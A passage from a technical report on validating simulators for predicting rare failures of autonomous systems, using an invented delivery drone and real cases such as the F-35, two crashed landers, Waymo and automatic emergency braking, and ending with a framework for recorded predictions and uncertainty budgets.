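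He and colleagues describe a version for traffic. When two road users cross the same spot, the *post-encroachment time* is the time between the first leaving it and the second arriving. A value below zero means a crash. Analysts fit the distribution to the shortest times observed and calculate how often the time would fall below zero. The method is attractive because all the data can come from real roads, so it doesn't need a simulator.

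For the drone, a closely related formula uses all the landings beyond some threshold. If the threshold is 1 metre,

P(more than 5 m) = P(more than 1 m) × (1 + 4*ξ*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the scale of the tail in metres and *ξ* sets its shape. When *ξ* is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−4/*σ*). When *ξ* is negative, the tail ends at a definite distance, beyond which the estimated rate is zero.

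Suppose one landing in 1,000 is more than 1 metre from the centre of the pad and *σ* is 0.5. The predicted rate of far landings then depends on the shape as follows.

| Shape *ξ* | Far landings per million flights |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 8.4 |

After 100,000 real landings, the developer would have about 100 distances beyond 1 metre, enough to estimate the shape with a standard error of about 0.1. If the best estimate were zero, all the values in the table would be plausible. Even the highest rate in the table is below the 30 per million that the rule of three would give for 100,000 landings with no far landing, so applying the theory to near misses does add information.

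The theory extrapolates by assuming that far landings are more extreme cases of whatever causes the near ones. This is reasonable for drift in the wind but not for the sunlit skylight, since that failure may have no milder version to extrapolate from. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software in general, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than because some measurable stress is too high. Li et al. recommend designing driving programs so that passing a hard case guarantees passing easier ones, which would make extrapolation easier to defend. He et al. warn that the theory's assumptions may fail in most practical cases, and that errors in the fitted parameters add to the uncertainty.

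### Conservative Bayesian inference

The drone's engineers have reviewed the design and built earlier drones, and a Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge as a starting belief alongside the test results. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an expert gives only a level of confidence in a claim, and the analyst assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. This addresses the usual objection to Bayesian analysis, which is that the analyst has to specify a complete probability distribution that nobody can justify in detail.

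Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the idea that some doubt about a safety claim is nearly always unavoidable, so expert judgement will continue to matter. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the drone has no more than one far landing per million flights. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the chance that the drone fails on every flight, which makes the expected failure rate about 1 in 100. Flights without a far landing soon rule that out. After 10,000 of them, the worst case is a drone that fails about once in 10,000 flights, since a less reliable one would probably have failed already.

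| Expert's confidence in "at most 1 per million" | Worst-case expected rate before any flights | Worst-case expected rate after 10,000 flights without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1.4 per million |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 4.9 per million |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 29 per million |

The figure in the first row is better than the 300 per million that the rule of three would allow after the same flights, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini showed how hard it is to justify such confidence. If a company's development method has met its target on all of *n* earlier products, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes justify about 92% confidence, and 99% requires 98 successes. The company would also have to know that each earlier drone achieved one in a million,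 which takes millions of flights per drone.

Basing the 99% on simulation does not help either, because the expert would then need to be 99% confident in how the simulator treats very rare failures. The method is still useful because it makes people state how much of a claim rests on judgement. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* acknowledges that some of its results are very conservative, and suggests that they can serve as a warning against claims based on looser reasoning.

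### Independent simulators

If simulators built by different teams miss failures independently, which is again an assumption, combining them would be an easy way to lower the model-error floor. Two simulators that each miss 10% of real failures would together miss only 1%, and a third with the same miss rate would bring this down to 0.1%.

In a well-known 1986 experiment, the best-known evidence on shared software failures, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separately built simulators also seem likely to share failures, because their builders read the same research, use the same weather records and lack data on the same rare events, so they leave out the same things, such as a landing pad on a boat.

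Experiments also cannot show that simulators are independent for very rare failures, where independence matters most. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure. Testers can therefore disprove independence only if the programs fail together often enough to notice.

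Disagreement between simulators, such as their conflicting results for the lane-keeping software, is more useful than agreement because it shows the developer where to run the next physical trial.

### Provable probabilistic safety

The most ambitious of these proposals comes from He and colleagues, who argue that proving a robot or driverless car safe in every situation is impractical, and that ordinary simulated testing gives no guarantee. They propose aiming for *provable probabilistic safety*, which means proving that the overall failure rate is below a stated threshold, and then lowering the threshold as the system improves.

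Their plan is to divide all possible scenarios into two groups. For the simpler ones, engineers prove mathematically that the system never fails. For the rest, they sample scenarios and calculate the limit in the formula given earlier, including the system and environment errors. Reporting this limit is more honest than reporting only a simulated failure rate, because calculating it requires a numerical estimate of those errors.

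If the proof covers 99% of flights, every run can go to the remaining 1%, which is like having 100 times as many runs. But the paper's supplement shows that this shrinks only the sampling error. The system and environment errors stay the same, because they came entirely from the scenarios outside the proof. So the proof speeds up the part of the problem that computers could already solve. The proof also adds an assumption, because it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real ones may not match it (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

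One of the statistical methods that He and colleagues review is another form of the rule of three. After *N* samples without a failure, it gives confidence 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ that the failure rate is at most *ε*. At 95% confidence, *ε* is about 3/*N*. If the samples come from a simulator, this limit applies to the failure rate in the simulator.

To measure the remaining errors, the researchers suggest comparing real and simulated scenarios, correcting the simulator where they differ most, and estimating how much more or less likely each scenario is in reality than in simulation. These steps are sensible, but they all need real data about the rare scenarios. The researchers call the problem hard and present their proposal as a roadmap. They accept that a single software update can change the system error so much that engineers have to repeat the proof.

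### The claims that survive

Developers can confirm that a particular failure is possible without knowing its rate. If the simulated drone lands on a skylight, the developer can put a skylight in a field and see whether the real drone lands on it too. One such landing would confirm that the failure can happen, however rare skylights are.

Simulation can still support limited comparisons between designs. If a new release has half as many simulated far landings as the old one, and the simulator treats both alike, that is good evidence that the new release is better at avoiding those kinds of failure. It might still be worse overall. If the simulated rates are 1 and 2 per million, and failures that occur only in reality could reach 300 per million, a difference in those real-only failures could easily reverse the ranking.

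Conditional rates are often the most useful results for rare events. "If a motor stops, at most 6% of flights end in a far landing" describes a fairly common outcome in a rare situation, so a few hundred paired trials can support it. The developer has to state the condition whenever they report the rate. Multiplying the conditional rate by the rate of stopped motors gives the rate of far landings due to stopped motors. Adding up such results for several causes gives a total for those causes only.

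A developer can also claim an upper limit on the overall failure rate within the conditions covered by paired trials, as long as the limit is no stricter than those trials allow. Such a limit is strict enough for some systems. He et al. give one failure in 10,000 items as a threshold for large-scale use of robots that handle goods. Showing that takes about 30,000 items without a failure, which a robot handling one every ten seconds would complete in three and a half days. Littlewood and Strigini reported that guidelines for the British nuclear industry set the same figure, one failure in 10,000 demands, as the best anyone could assume for safety-critical software. A plant that needed a lower risk also had to have a separate safety mechanism.

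## Predictions compared with what happened

Years of service can sometimes confirm a prediction about rare failures, which a few hundred paired trials cannot do. Few comparisons of predictions with actual service are public, and many of them concern things that went wrong. The best-documented cases involve a fighter aircraft, two space landers, Waymo's driverless cars and automatic emergency braking.

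### The F-35's simulated missions

The US F-35 fighter has a pilot, but its mission software combines data from many sensors into one picture of nearby aircraft and missile sites. Before the Pentagon decided on full-rate production, its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) had to assess how the aircraft would perform in combat. The test plan included 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator that runs the aircraft's software with real pilots at the controls.

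Test teams could not fly these missions in real aircraft because US test ranges lack the types and numbers of modern air defences that a well-armed opponent would have. In its annual report for 2020, DOT&E described the simulator as the only place, other than combat with such an opponent, to evaluate the F-35 adequately. Pilots attacked enemy aircraft, air defences and ground targets in 31 of the missions, defended against cruise missiles in 22, and defended against manned aircraft in 11. Current and former military pilots flew the enemy aircraft from separate cockpits.

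The live flights were partly simulated too. The two sides could not fire real missiles at each other, so computers calculated each missile's path and which aircraft it would have destroyed. Other software gave the F-35 pilots simulated missile warnings. According to DOT&E (2024), that software tracked missiles with perfect accuracy and could show a pilot a radar track even when the radar was on standby. The warnings were very probably much better than a pilot would get in combat, which sometimes biased the result in the F-35's favour. The size of that bias is unknown because safety rules forbid the tests against live missiles that would measure the error.

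The simulator took years longer than planned. POGO's *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy* describes problems with VSim, an earlier simulator intended for the same tests. By late 2020 its replacement was more than three years late, and DOT&E expected the missions to finish in mid-to-late 2021. According to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, there was no official date the next year. In 2022 the estimate was the end of August 2023, which DOT&E considered at risk. Pilots completed the missions on 21 September 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) attributed the delays to technical problems and the pandemic, and noted that the manufacturer had by then built more than 900 of the aircraft.

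The F-35 programme's executive committee had accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September. It still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in its models of the F-35, the surroundings and other forces. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the tests would be adequate. The count of 65 does not measure how serious the deficiencies were, since one wrong missile model could matter more than dozens of small faults.

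DOT&E completed its report on the tests in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the following month. The public version leaves out the mission results but includes DOT&E's judgment that, for the main combat missions, the simulated outcomes were a more credible guide to real combat than the live ones. This conclusion is unusual, since physical trials usually correct a simulator, but it is reasonable given how little the live enemy resembled a real one. Only one of the live missions to defend airspace against manned aircraft included an aircraft representing the latest generation of enemy fighter.

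The simulator's models cannot predict how well a radar or jammer will work once installed in the aircraft, so the test teams had to measure that in flight and check the models against the measurements. DOT&E did not conclude that the simulator could replace flying, and it warned that the simulator was validated for a fairly narrow range of threats and conditions and that its results do not extend reliably to more advanced enemies.

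The simulated missions also assumed that every aircraft worked, so their results left out the effect of aircraft availability on operational performance. In 13 of the 20 combined attack missions on the test ranges, too few aircraft were available for the planned formations of four aircraft of the same version. Across the US fleet, only 30% of F-35s could perform all their assigned missions in the year to September 2023.

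The results also apply to old software, because the simulator ran the version that the aircraft had used when formal flight trials began in 2018. DOT&E accepted this because later versions had added few capabilities, but it did not use the simulator to test those versions. In 2024 DOT&E expected accreditation for a newer release, 30R08, in fiscal year 2026. A year later the date had slipped to early fiscal 2027, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. Developers had planned three iterations of 30R08 and needed at least 13. DOT&E also called it unacceptable that the programme had ordered only one update of the simulated aircraft beyond the one due the following year.

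Outsiders cannot check whether the simulated missions predicted combat correctly. The predictions are secret, and only a war against a heavily armed opponent would test them fully.

### Two landers that misjudged their altitude

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon in April 2023. It had planned to land on a plain with few craters, but switched to a site near Atlas, a large crater, after the lander's main design review in February 2021. SpaceNews reports that the company changed sites to make the mission more beneficial to itself and its customers.

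On the way to its new landing site, the Hakuto-R lander crossed the crater's rim, a cliff about 3 km high. Its altitude reading changed abruptly and no longer matched the software's own estimate. The software was designed to reject implausible readings in case the sensor broke. According to Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused by a crater*, the software treated the correct reading as a fault and ignored the sensor from then on. Universe Today's *HAKUTO-R's Software Got Confused at the Last Minute* reports that the lander was still about 5 km up when its estimated altitude reached zero. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and crashed.

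ispace had simulated the landing many times. ispace (2023) concluded that the simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the route, and that the late change of site had affected its plans for testing. The simulator's physics may have been perfectly good. Maps of the Moon already showed the crater, so this was not a condition that nobody could have foreseen. The simulations tested a safety feature without the kind of terrain that would make it fail.

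The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander at Mars in October 2016 because a model of its motion was wrong. When the parachute opened, the lander swung much faster than simulations had predicted, and the sensor that measured its rotation stayed at the top of its range for about a second. ESA's *ExoMars 2016 – Schiaparelli Anomaly Inquiry* (2017) found that engineers had expected this to last only 15 milliseconds. The software kept adding up the maximum rotation rate, so its estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which meant it calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

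The error became fatal when the radar started measuring the distance to the ground. To turn that distance into an altitude, the software used

altitude = distance × cos(tilt)

The cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become an altitude of about −3.9 km. The software calculated that the lander was below the ground, so it released the parachute, fired the engines for 3 seconds instead of about 30, and switched to surface mode. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

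One of the inquiry's criticisms was that the modelling allowed too little for uncertainty in the parachute's behaviour. After the crash, engineers fed the faulty rotation data into a simulation of the control system, and it reproduced the false altitude. The simulated software therefore already contained the fault, but the modelled parachute motion was too mild to trigger it. Engineers could have found the fault without knowing how the parachute would really move, by feeding the software a second of maximum readings.

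More runs of the same simulations would probably not have saved either lander. The two losses also show why there is no simple rule for handling strange readings. ispace's software discarded correct sensor readings, while Schiaparelli's kept relying on a wrong estimate. Rejecting surprising data sooner might have helped at Mars, but would not have at the Moon.

### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

In 2021 Waymo published *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, in which John Scanlon, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues tested its driving software in simulations of real fatal crashes. They reconstructed 72 crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its first driverless taxi service, and replaced one of the drivers with the software. If a crash involved two vehicles, they could test the software in either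 role, which gave 91 simulations.

| Role of the simulated Waymo car | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Driver who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In the cases with no change, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

Many people who cause fatal crashes are speeding, drunk or running a red light, so software that only obeys traffic law would avoid a large share of the crashes in the first row. This makes the perfect score there less impressive. The second row is a harder test because the software had to deal with someone else's mistake.

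Neither row predicts how many crashes the cars will have. Let *H* be the crash rate of human drivers, *a* the share of their crashes that the software would avoid, and *N* the rate of new crashes that a human driver would not have had. The software's crash rate is then

*H*(1 − *a*) + *N*

The study helps estimate *a*, but a set of human crashes contains no information about *N*. If the software avoided 90% of human crashes but had new crashes at a tenth of the human rate, its crash rate would be only 80% lower than human drivers' rate.

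Crash rates measured in service include both terms. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million driverless miles. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's online safety data, which covered 96 million miles through June 2025, showed 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 80% fewer with any injury.

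These results are in the same direction as the simulations, and suggest that *N* has been small for crashes that injure people. They do not test the prediction about fatal crashes, because human drivers would have had only about one death over the same distance, at the US average of about one per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had also moved from the wide suburban roads of Chandler to cities such as San Francisco and Los Angeles, and its engineers had changed the software many times.

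One fatal crash resembled the cases that the simulated software could not prevent. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A stopped car cannot avoid this kind of crash by driving carefully, but a single crash is weak evidence for the study's conclusions.

### Waymo and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because they could drive past such buses. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo told the district that it had updated the software.

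The violations continued after the recall. Austin reported more in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, one car had sent a remote assistant a query about whether the school bus ahead had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

Waymo has not made public whether its simulations showed these failures before they happened on the road, or whether they predicted that the update would work. If the simulations were wrong, Waymo may not have simulated enough encounters with school buses, or the simulated buses may have been easier to recognise than real ones. The simulations may also have modelled the cars well but included only correct answers from remote assistants. Each explanation would require a different fix, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

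The violations would not have appeared in Waymo's crash rates either, because the cars did not hit anyone. The school district had evidence because cameras on its buses record vehicles that pass illegally. A company can therefore have a very good crash record while its cars repeatedly do something dangerous, and the risk may go unnoticed unless someone else is watching for it.

### Automatic emergency braking

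Researchers have made better comparisons for automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent, because millions of cars have it and police and insurers record many of their crashes. Kristofer Kusano and Hampton Gabler (2012) simulated how about 1,400 real rear-end crashes would have gone if the rear car had warned the driver, strengthened the driver's braking and finally braked by itself. Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, later compared the crash rates of real cars with and without warnings and automatic braking.

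Samantha Haus and colleagues (2019) simulated what an idealised braking system would have done in real pedestrian crashes. Cicchino (2022) then measured the effect of the systems on sale.

| | Predicted by simulation | Observed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 7.7% fewer | 50% fewer |
| Injuries in rear-end crashes | 50% fewer belted drivers with moderate to fatal injuries | 56% fewer crashes with injuries |
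| Pedestrians | Risk of death more than 80% lower | 27% fewer crashes |

The first prediction was far too low if read as a forecast for all rear-end crashes. This is partly because Kusano and Gabler used crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, while Cicchino's police records also included milder ones, which are easier to prevent. The simulated system also started braking without driver input very late, about 0.45 seconds before impact.

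A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at speed *v*, and its brakes come on *t* seconds before impact. The gap is then *vt*. If the car slows at a rate *a* and the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the car needs a gap of *v*²/(2*a*) to avoid a collision. It therefore avoids the crash only if

*v* ≤ 2*at*

A system that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can prevent crashes at closing speeds up to about 19 km/h if it starts braking 0.45 seconds before impact, and up to about 43 km/h if it starts one second before. A simulation can therefore describe one braking system accurately and still give a poor forecast for the systems manufacturers eventually sell.

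The injury figures are much closer, but they measure different things, so the agreement may be partly luck. The observed figures may also be skewed, because drivers who paid for automatic braking when it was optional may have been more careful. Still, other studies have found effects of similar size. Fildes and colleagues (2015) combined data from several countries and found 38% fewer rear-end crashes among cars with low-speed automatic braking. A partnership of carmakers and the US government reported in 2025 that the reduction had grown from 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 to 52% for models from 2021 to 2023.

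The prediction for pedestrians was too high, even allowing for the difference between deaths and crashes. Cicchino found no clear benefit on dark roads without street lights, and about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The predicted benefit of an idealised system that detects every pedestrian in time will therefore be largest in the conditions where real systems have performed worst.

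One prediction was too low and the other too high, so a standard allowance for optimism could not have corrected both. The errors came from specific assumptions about when the system would brake and whom it would detect.

### A record made mostly of failures

These cases are not a fair sample of simulated predictions. ESA holds an inquiry when a lander crashes, not when a simulation proves right, so even a method of prediction that succeeded 99 times in 100 would appear in accident reports only as a failure. Inquiries also look for errors in the simulator after a loss, though similar errors in other simulators may have done no harm.

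Some documented predictions have been correct. Before the Curiosity rover reached Mars in 2012, NASA published its expected landing area, an ellipse about 20 km long and 7 km wide. Curiosity landed about 2.4 km from the centre. This was a real prediction because NASA could not adjust the ellipse afterwards. But one landing inside the ellipse does not show that the predicted chance of a rare failure was right.

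Predictions that specific are uncommon. No developer in the cases involving aircraft or driverless cars published a predicted failure rate for a particular software release before it entered service. Without such a prediction, a company can search many simulated results afterwards and choose those that match what happened, perhaps without meaning to.

Software changes make the comparison harder still. At 1,000 flights a day, the invented delivery drone would take more than eight years to complete the 3 million flights needed to support a claim of one far landing in a million. If the developer released new software every month, each version would complete only about 30,000 flights, or 1% of the number needed. The developer could combine flights from many releases, but the total would describe a mixture of old versions rather than the one now flying.

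Developers also hold most of the data. US rules require companies to report many crashes involving automated cars, but mileage and any simulated results come largely from the companies themselves. Waymo has published more than most, and outside researchers can check parts of its crash comparisons, but not how often its simulator missed a failure that later happened on the road. That would require the simulated results for every release, including those Waymo had no reason to publish.

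## What a framework for prediction needs

A developer who writes down a prediction before testing it can't search the results for the ones that match. A framework for prediction sets out what the developer must record, in what order, and what happens if the prediction is wrong.

| Element | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | Release 4 will miss its pad on at most 300 of every 100,000 flights. The company will use this to decide whether to open a service in one town. |
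| Exposure | Severe gusts on 0.5% to 1% of flights, according to wind records |
| Simulator | Version 12, with its settings and scenario files |
| Domain of validity | Daytime landings on dry pads, in winds the team has flown in |
| Uncertainty budget | A range for each source of failures |
| Recorded prediction | One to eight failures in the next 50 landings in severe gusts |
| Comparison and correction | If the count falls outside that range, find the cause and run a new trial |
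| Monitoring in service | Weekly counts of failed landings, severe gusts and new kinds of flight |
| Withdrawal | Withdraw the claim if 40 or more of the first 10,000 flights fail |

### A claim tied to a decision

A useful claim specifies the software release, the place, the outcome and the rate. "The simulator is highly realistic" specifies none of these, so no result would clearly contradict it. A useful claim also specifies the decision it will inform, because that determines how much error the developer can accept. If the developer would open the service at any rate below 300 failures per 100,000 flights, a predicted range of 26 to 286 is good enough. If the limit were 100, the true rate could be on either side of it, and the developer would have a reason to pay for more measurements.

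The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers simulators that supply results for operational tests. It requires the organisation that accredits a simulator to set the acceptance criteria, including the acceptable uncertainty, at the start of the process.

In its 2025 guidebook on simulation, the Department of Defense advises against validating a simulator on broad outcomes such as overall mission success, because live tests rarely provide enough data to estimate them. It recommends using more specific measures that strongly affect success, such as the range at which an enemy detects an aircraft. This is sensible, but the resulting evidence is more about system performance than operational performance. The drone's developer can validate landings more easily than on-time deliveries, which also depend on cancelled flights and on how quickly supervisors answer. A claim about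 deliveries would need separate evidence on cancellations and supervisors' response times.

### Exposure, version and domain

Many validation plans deliberately leave exposure out. DoD Manual 5000.102 recommends experimental designs that spread tests across the whole range of conditions. These designs are good for finding where a simulator is inaccurate, but the developer needs separate exposure data, with its dates and places recorded, to weight the results.

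The manual also requires a version control plan for the simulator. For the drone, the plan has to cover the simulator's code, the wind model, the camera settings, the scenario files and the exact build of the landing software. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a changed result came from the drone or from the simulator.

Outside a model's domain of validity, engineers cannot rely on its output or its usual bias. In 2003, NASA engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The piece was hundreds of times larger than the debris in the model's validation tests. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage from small pieces. Columbia broke up on its return.

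In 2008, partly in response to the accident, NASA issued a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, which it has since revised. Under the standard, engineers score a simulation's credibility on several factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the treatment of uncertainty. A reader can then see, for example, that a simulation with excellent code has had almost no validation.

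DoD Manual 5000.102 deals with the same problem by requiring the validation plan to list any important condition that the tests will not vary and to state how much of the intended range the live data will cover. The accrediting organisation may have to refuse accreditation for any part of the range that has no live data.

### The uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget lists each source of doubt about a prediction, its size in the units of the claim, and what would reduce it. The Department of Defense distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples, from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Analysts can often describe knowledge uncertainty only as a range, without probabilities. DoD Manual 5000.102 requires reports to quantify both kinds, even if some of the numbers are rough estimates.

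For severe gusts, the paired trials gave a failure rate of 8% ± 2.8 points, or 5.2% to 10.8%. Suppose the wind records show only that severe gusts affect between 0.5% and 1% of flights. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives

lowest: 100,000 × 0.005 × 0.052 = 26 failures

highest: 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.108 = 108 failures

If both ranges were 95% intervals with independent errors, the combined interval would be narrower, about 31 to 89, because both errors are unlikely to be extreme at the same time. But the exposure range comes partly from not knowing how next year's weather will compare with the records, so the wider range is safer to report.

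The next table shows how different measurements would narrow it, if the best estimates stayed in the middle of their ranges.

| Measurement | Failures in 100,000 flights | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 to 108 | 82 |
| Halve the error in the failure rate | 33 to 94 | 61 |
| Halve the error in the exposure | 33 to 95 | 62 |
| Halve both | 41 to 82 | 41 |
| Learn the exact failure rate | 40 to 80 | 40 |
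| Learn the exact exposure | 39 to 81 | 42 |

The failure rate and the exposure contribute almost equally to the prediction's error, so the choice depends on which is easier to measure more precisely. Halving the error in the failure rate takes four times as many paired landings, or another 600 in severe gusts. Halving the error in the exposure takes about 18,000 independent wind readings, but gauges at 50 pads would supply that many in a year with one reading each per day, without any flights. Readings from the same storm are not independent, so the developer would also want older records from a nearby weather station. Even so, it is probably better to start with the wind readings.

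A developer can use a simulator to compare possible trials in this way before paying for them. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, DoD recommends predicting how much each live test would improve knowledge of the system, then choosing the most efficient test programme.

Severe gusts are only one line of the full budget.

| Source of failures | Failures in 100,000 flights | Basis for the upper figure |
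|---|---|---|
| Severe gusts | 26 to 108 | Paired landings and wind records |
| Calm air and gusts, predicted by the simulator | 0 to 28 | Simulated rates, some of which may be false alarms |
| Calm air and gusts, missed by the simulator | 0 to 30 | 10,000 ordinary paired flights without such a failure |
| Kinds of flight not in the records | 0 to 120 | Good-Turing estimate, assuming all of them fail |
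| Total | 26 to 286 | |

The third line could easily be the largest. If the developer had flown only 200 ordinary pairs, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1,500 missed failures in 100,000 flights. Few engineers would believe that the drone fails so often in good weather, and experience with earlier drones might justify a lower figure, but the budget should label that figure as a judgement. The developer could replace that judgement with evidence in ten days by running a trial service of 1,000 flights a day and simulating each flight.

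### Recording the prediction, then comparing

Before the next trial, the developer stores the prediction with a date, the versions of the drone's software and the simulator, and the rule for judging the result. At a failure rate of 8%, 50 landings in severe gusts should produce about four failures. Allowing for random variation and for the uncertainty in the 8%, the number has about a 95% chance of being between one and eight.

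This is a weak test, because a drone with a true failure rate of 12% would usually pass it too. The developer can strengthen the test by also predicting how far from the centre each landing will be, since fifty distances contain far more information than a count of four or five failures. The developer makes each prediction after the team has measured the wind but before anyone looks at the result.

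DoD Manual 5000.102 calls for a repeated cycle of predicting, testing live and refining the simulator. It bars validation with data used to create, fit or train the simulator, so a developer who uses the 50 landings to correct an error has to fly another 50. It also requires reports to track how well the simulator agrees with later live tests, so a simulator that needs a new correction after every trial should be easy to spot.

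### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once the drone is in service, the developer can check the inputs to the prediction as well as its result. In the first 10,000 flights, the drone should meet 50 to 100 severe gusts but miss its pad only 3 to 11 times. A change in the weather will therefore show up in the wind data sooner than in the failures.

Before the service opens, the developer also needs to write a rule for withdrawing the claim. If the true rate were 300 per 100,000, the first 10,000 flights would produce 30 failures on average, with about a 5% chance of 40 or more. If the true rate were twice as high, 40 or more would be almost certain. The rule could therefore be to withdraw the claim at 40 failures. Storms cause many failures at once, so one stormy week could trigger the rule even if the claim were true, but this is a reason to investigate quickly, not to ignore the rule. To check every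 week, the developer would need a sequential method such as an e-process.

A count too low to contradict the claim can still be informative. Twenty failures in 10,000 flights would be more than twice the nine or so that the simulator predicts, so the developer should look for the cause before relying on the simulator again.

The rule is simpler for very rare failures, where one occurrence should be enough to suspend the developer's claim. For example, a developer might claim one far landing per million flights for a release that makes 30,000 flights before the next replaces it. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing even one far landing in those flights is about 3%.

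The company could withdraw a claim without grounding every drone, either by not flying in severe gusts or by going back to the previous release. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to support such options, including reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode. It also requires a plan for monitoring the system in service and criteria for when to test it again.

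### What a software update does to earlier evidence

Some earlier evidence is still useful after an update to the landing software. Evidence about the weather and tests of the rotors do not depend on that software, but evidence about how the whole drone behaves usually does.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| New landing software | Wind records, tests of the gust, rotor and camera models | New simulated failure rates and some paired landings |
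| Retrained vision network | The same | The same, with paired landings in each kind of light |
| New rotors | Wind records, tests of the camera model | Rotor tests and paired landings in gusts |
| New version of the simulator | All real landings | New simulated copies of them, and fresh landings if the developer tuned it on the old ones |
| Service in a new town | Tests in conditions that both towns share | Exposure, and tests in any new conditions |

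A good way to check a developer's claim that a change was too small to matter is to run the old and new releases through the whole scenario library. Any difference in behaviour shows where to look, but identical results are weaker evidence because the library may not contain the situation in which the releases differ. The Department of Defense requires test plans for AI-enabled systems to track versions of models and data and to identify how changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

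Simulation also has an advantage over physical trials for comparing two releases, because it can test both in exactly the same gusts. For example, the developer could run each release on the same 2,000 simulated landings in severe gusts.

| | Old release fails | Old release lands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release fails | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| New release lands | 30 | 1,810 | 1,840 |
| Total | 180 | 1,820 | 2,000 |

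The old release fails on 9% of landings, with a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points, and the new one fails on 8%, ±1.2 points. The difference is 1 point, ±0.6. The developer therefore knows the difference more precisely than either rate, and can be fairly sure that the new release does better in the simulator.

This works because most of the chance variation affects both releases equally. If *A* and *B* are the outcomes of one landing with the old and new releases, then over *n* landings

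variance of the difference = (var *A* + var *B* − 2 cov(*A*, *B*))/*n*

The covariance is large here because the releases mostly fail in the same gusts, so subtracting it removes most of the variance. If each release had been tested on its own random set of 2,000 gusts, the covariance would have been zero and the interval would have been ±1.7 points, too wide to show which release was better. Separate sets would have required about eight times as many landings to give the same precision as the shared gusts.

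The simulator must generate the wind from a separate sequence of random numbers. If the wind shares a sequence with other parts of the program, one extra random draw by the new release will change every later gust. The developer should run the old release twice on the same landings. If 40 outcomes change between those two runs, most of the individual differences between the releases may be noise too.

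The result is still only a simulated difference. The developer can check whether the simulator's errors have changed by collecting a small number of new pairs of real and simulated flights. In the first 200 pairs, the real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 10, or 5%. Suppose the developer flies the new release 50 times in severe gusts and will stop using the old correction if six or more outcomes disagree. If the disagreement rate is still 5%, there is only a 4% chance of rejecting the correction by mistake. The test has a 95% chance of catching a rise to 20%, but only a 38% chance of catching a rise to 10%. A few dozen flights can therefore reveal a large change in the simulator's accuracy, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

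### How existing frameworks compare

The main frameworks all call for a stated use, some evidence that the simulator is credible within limits, and an account of those limits. They differ more on who decides what is good enough.

| Framework | Requirements for the simulator | Who sets the acceptance criteria | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.102 | Version control, quantified uncertainty, validation on fresh data | The accrediting test organisation, for each use | Live tests feed back into the simulator |
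| DoD Manual 5000.101 | The same as in 5000.102 | Each programme's test strategy | Monitoring plan and criteria for retesting |
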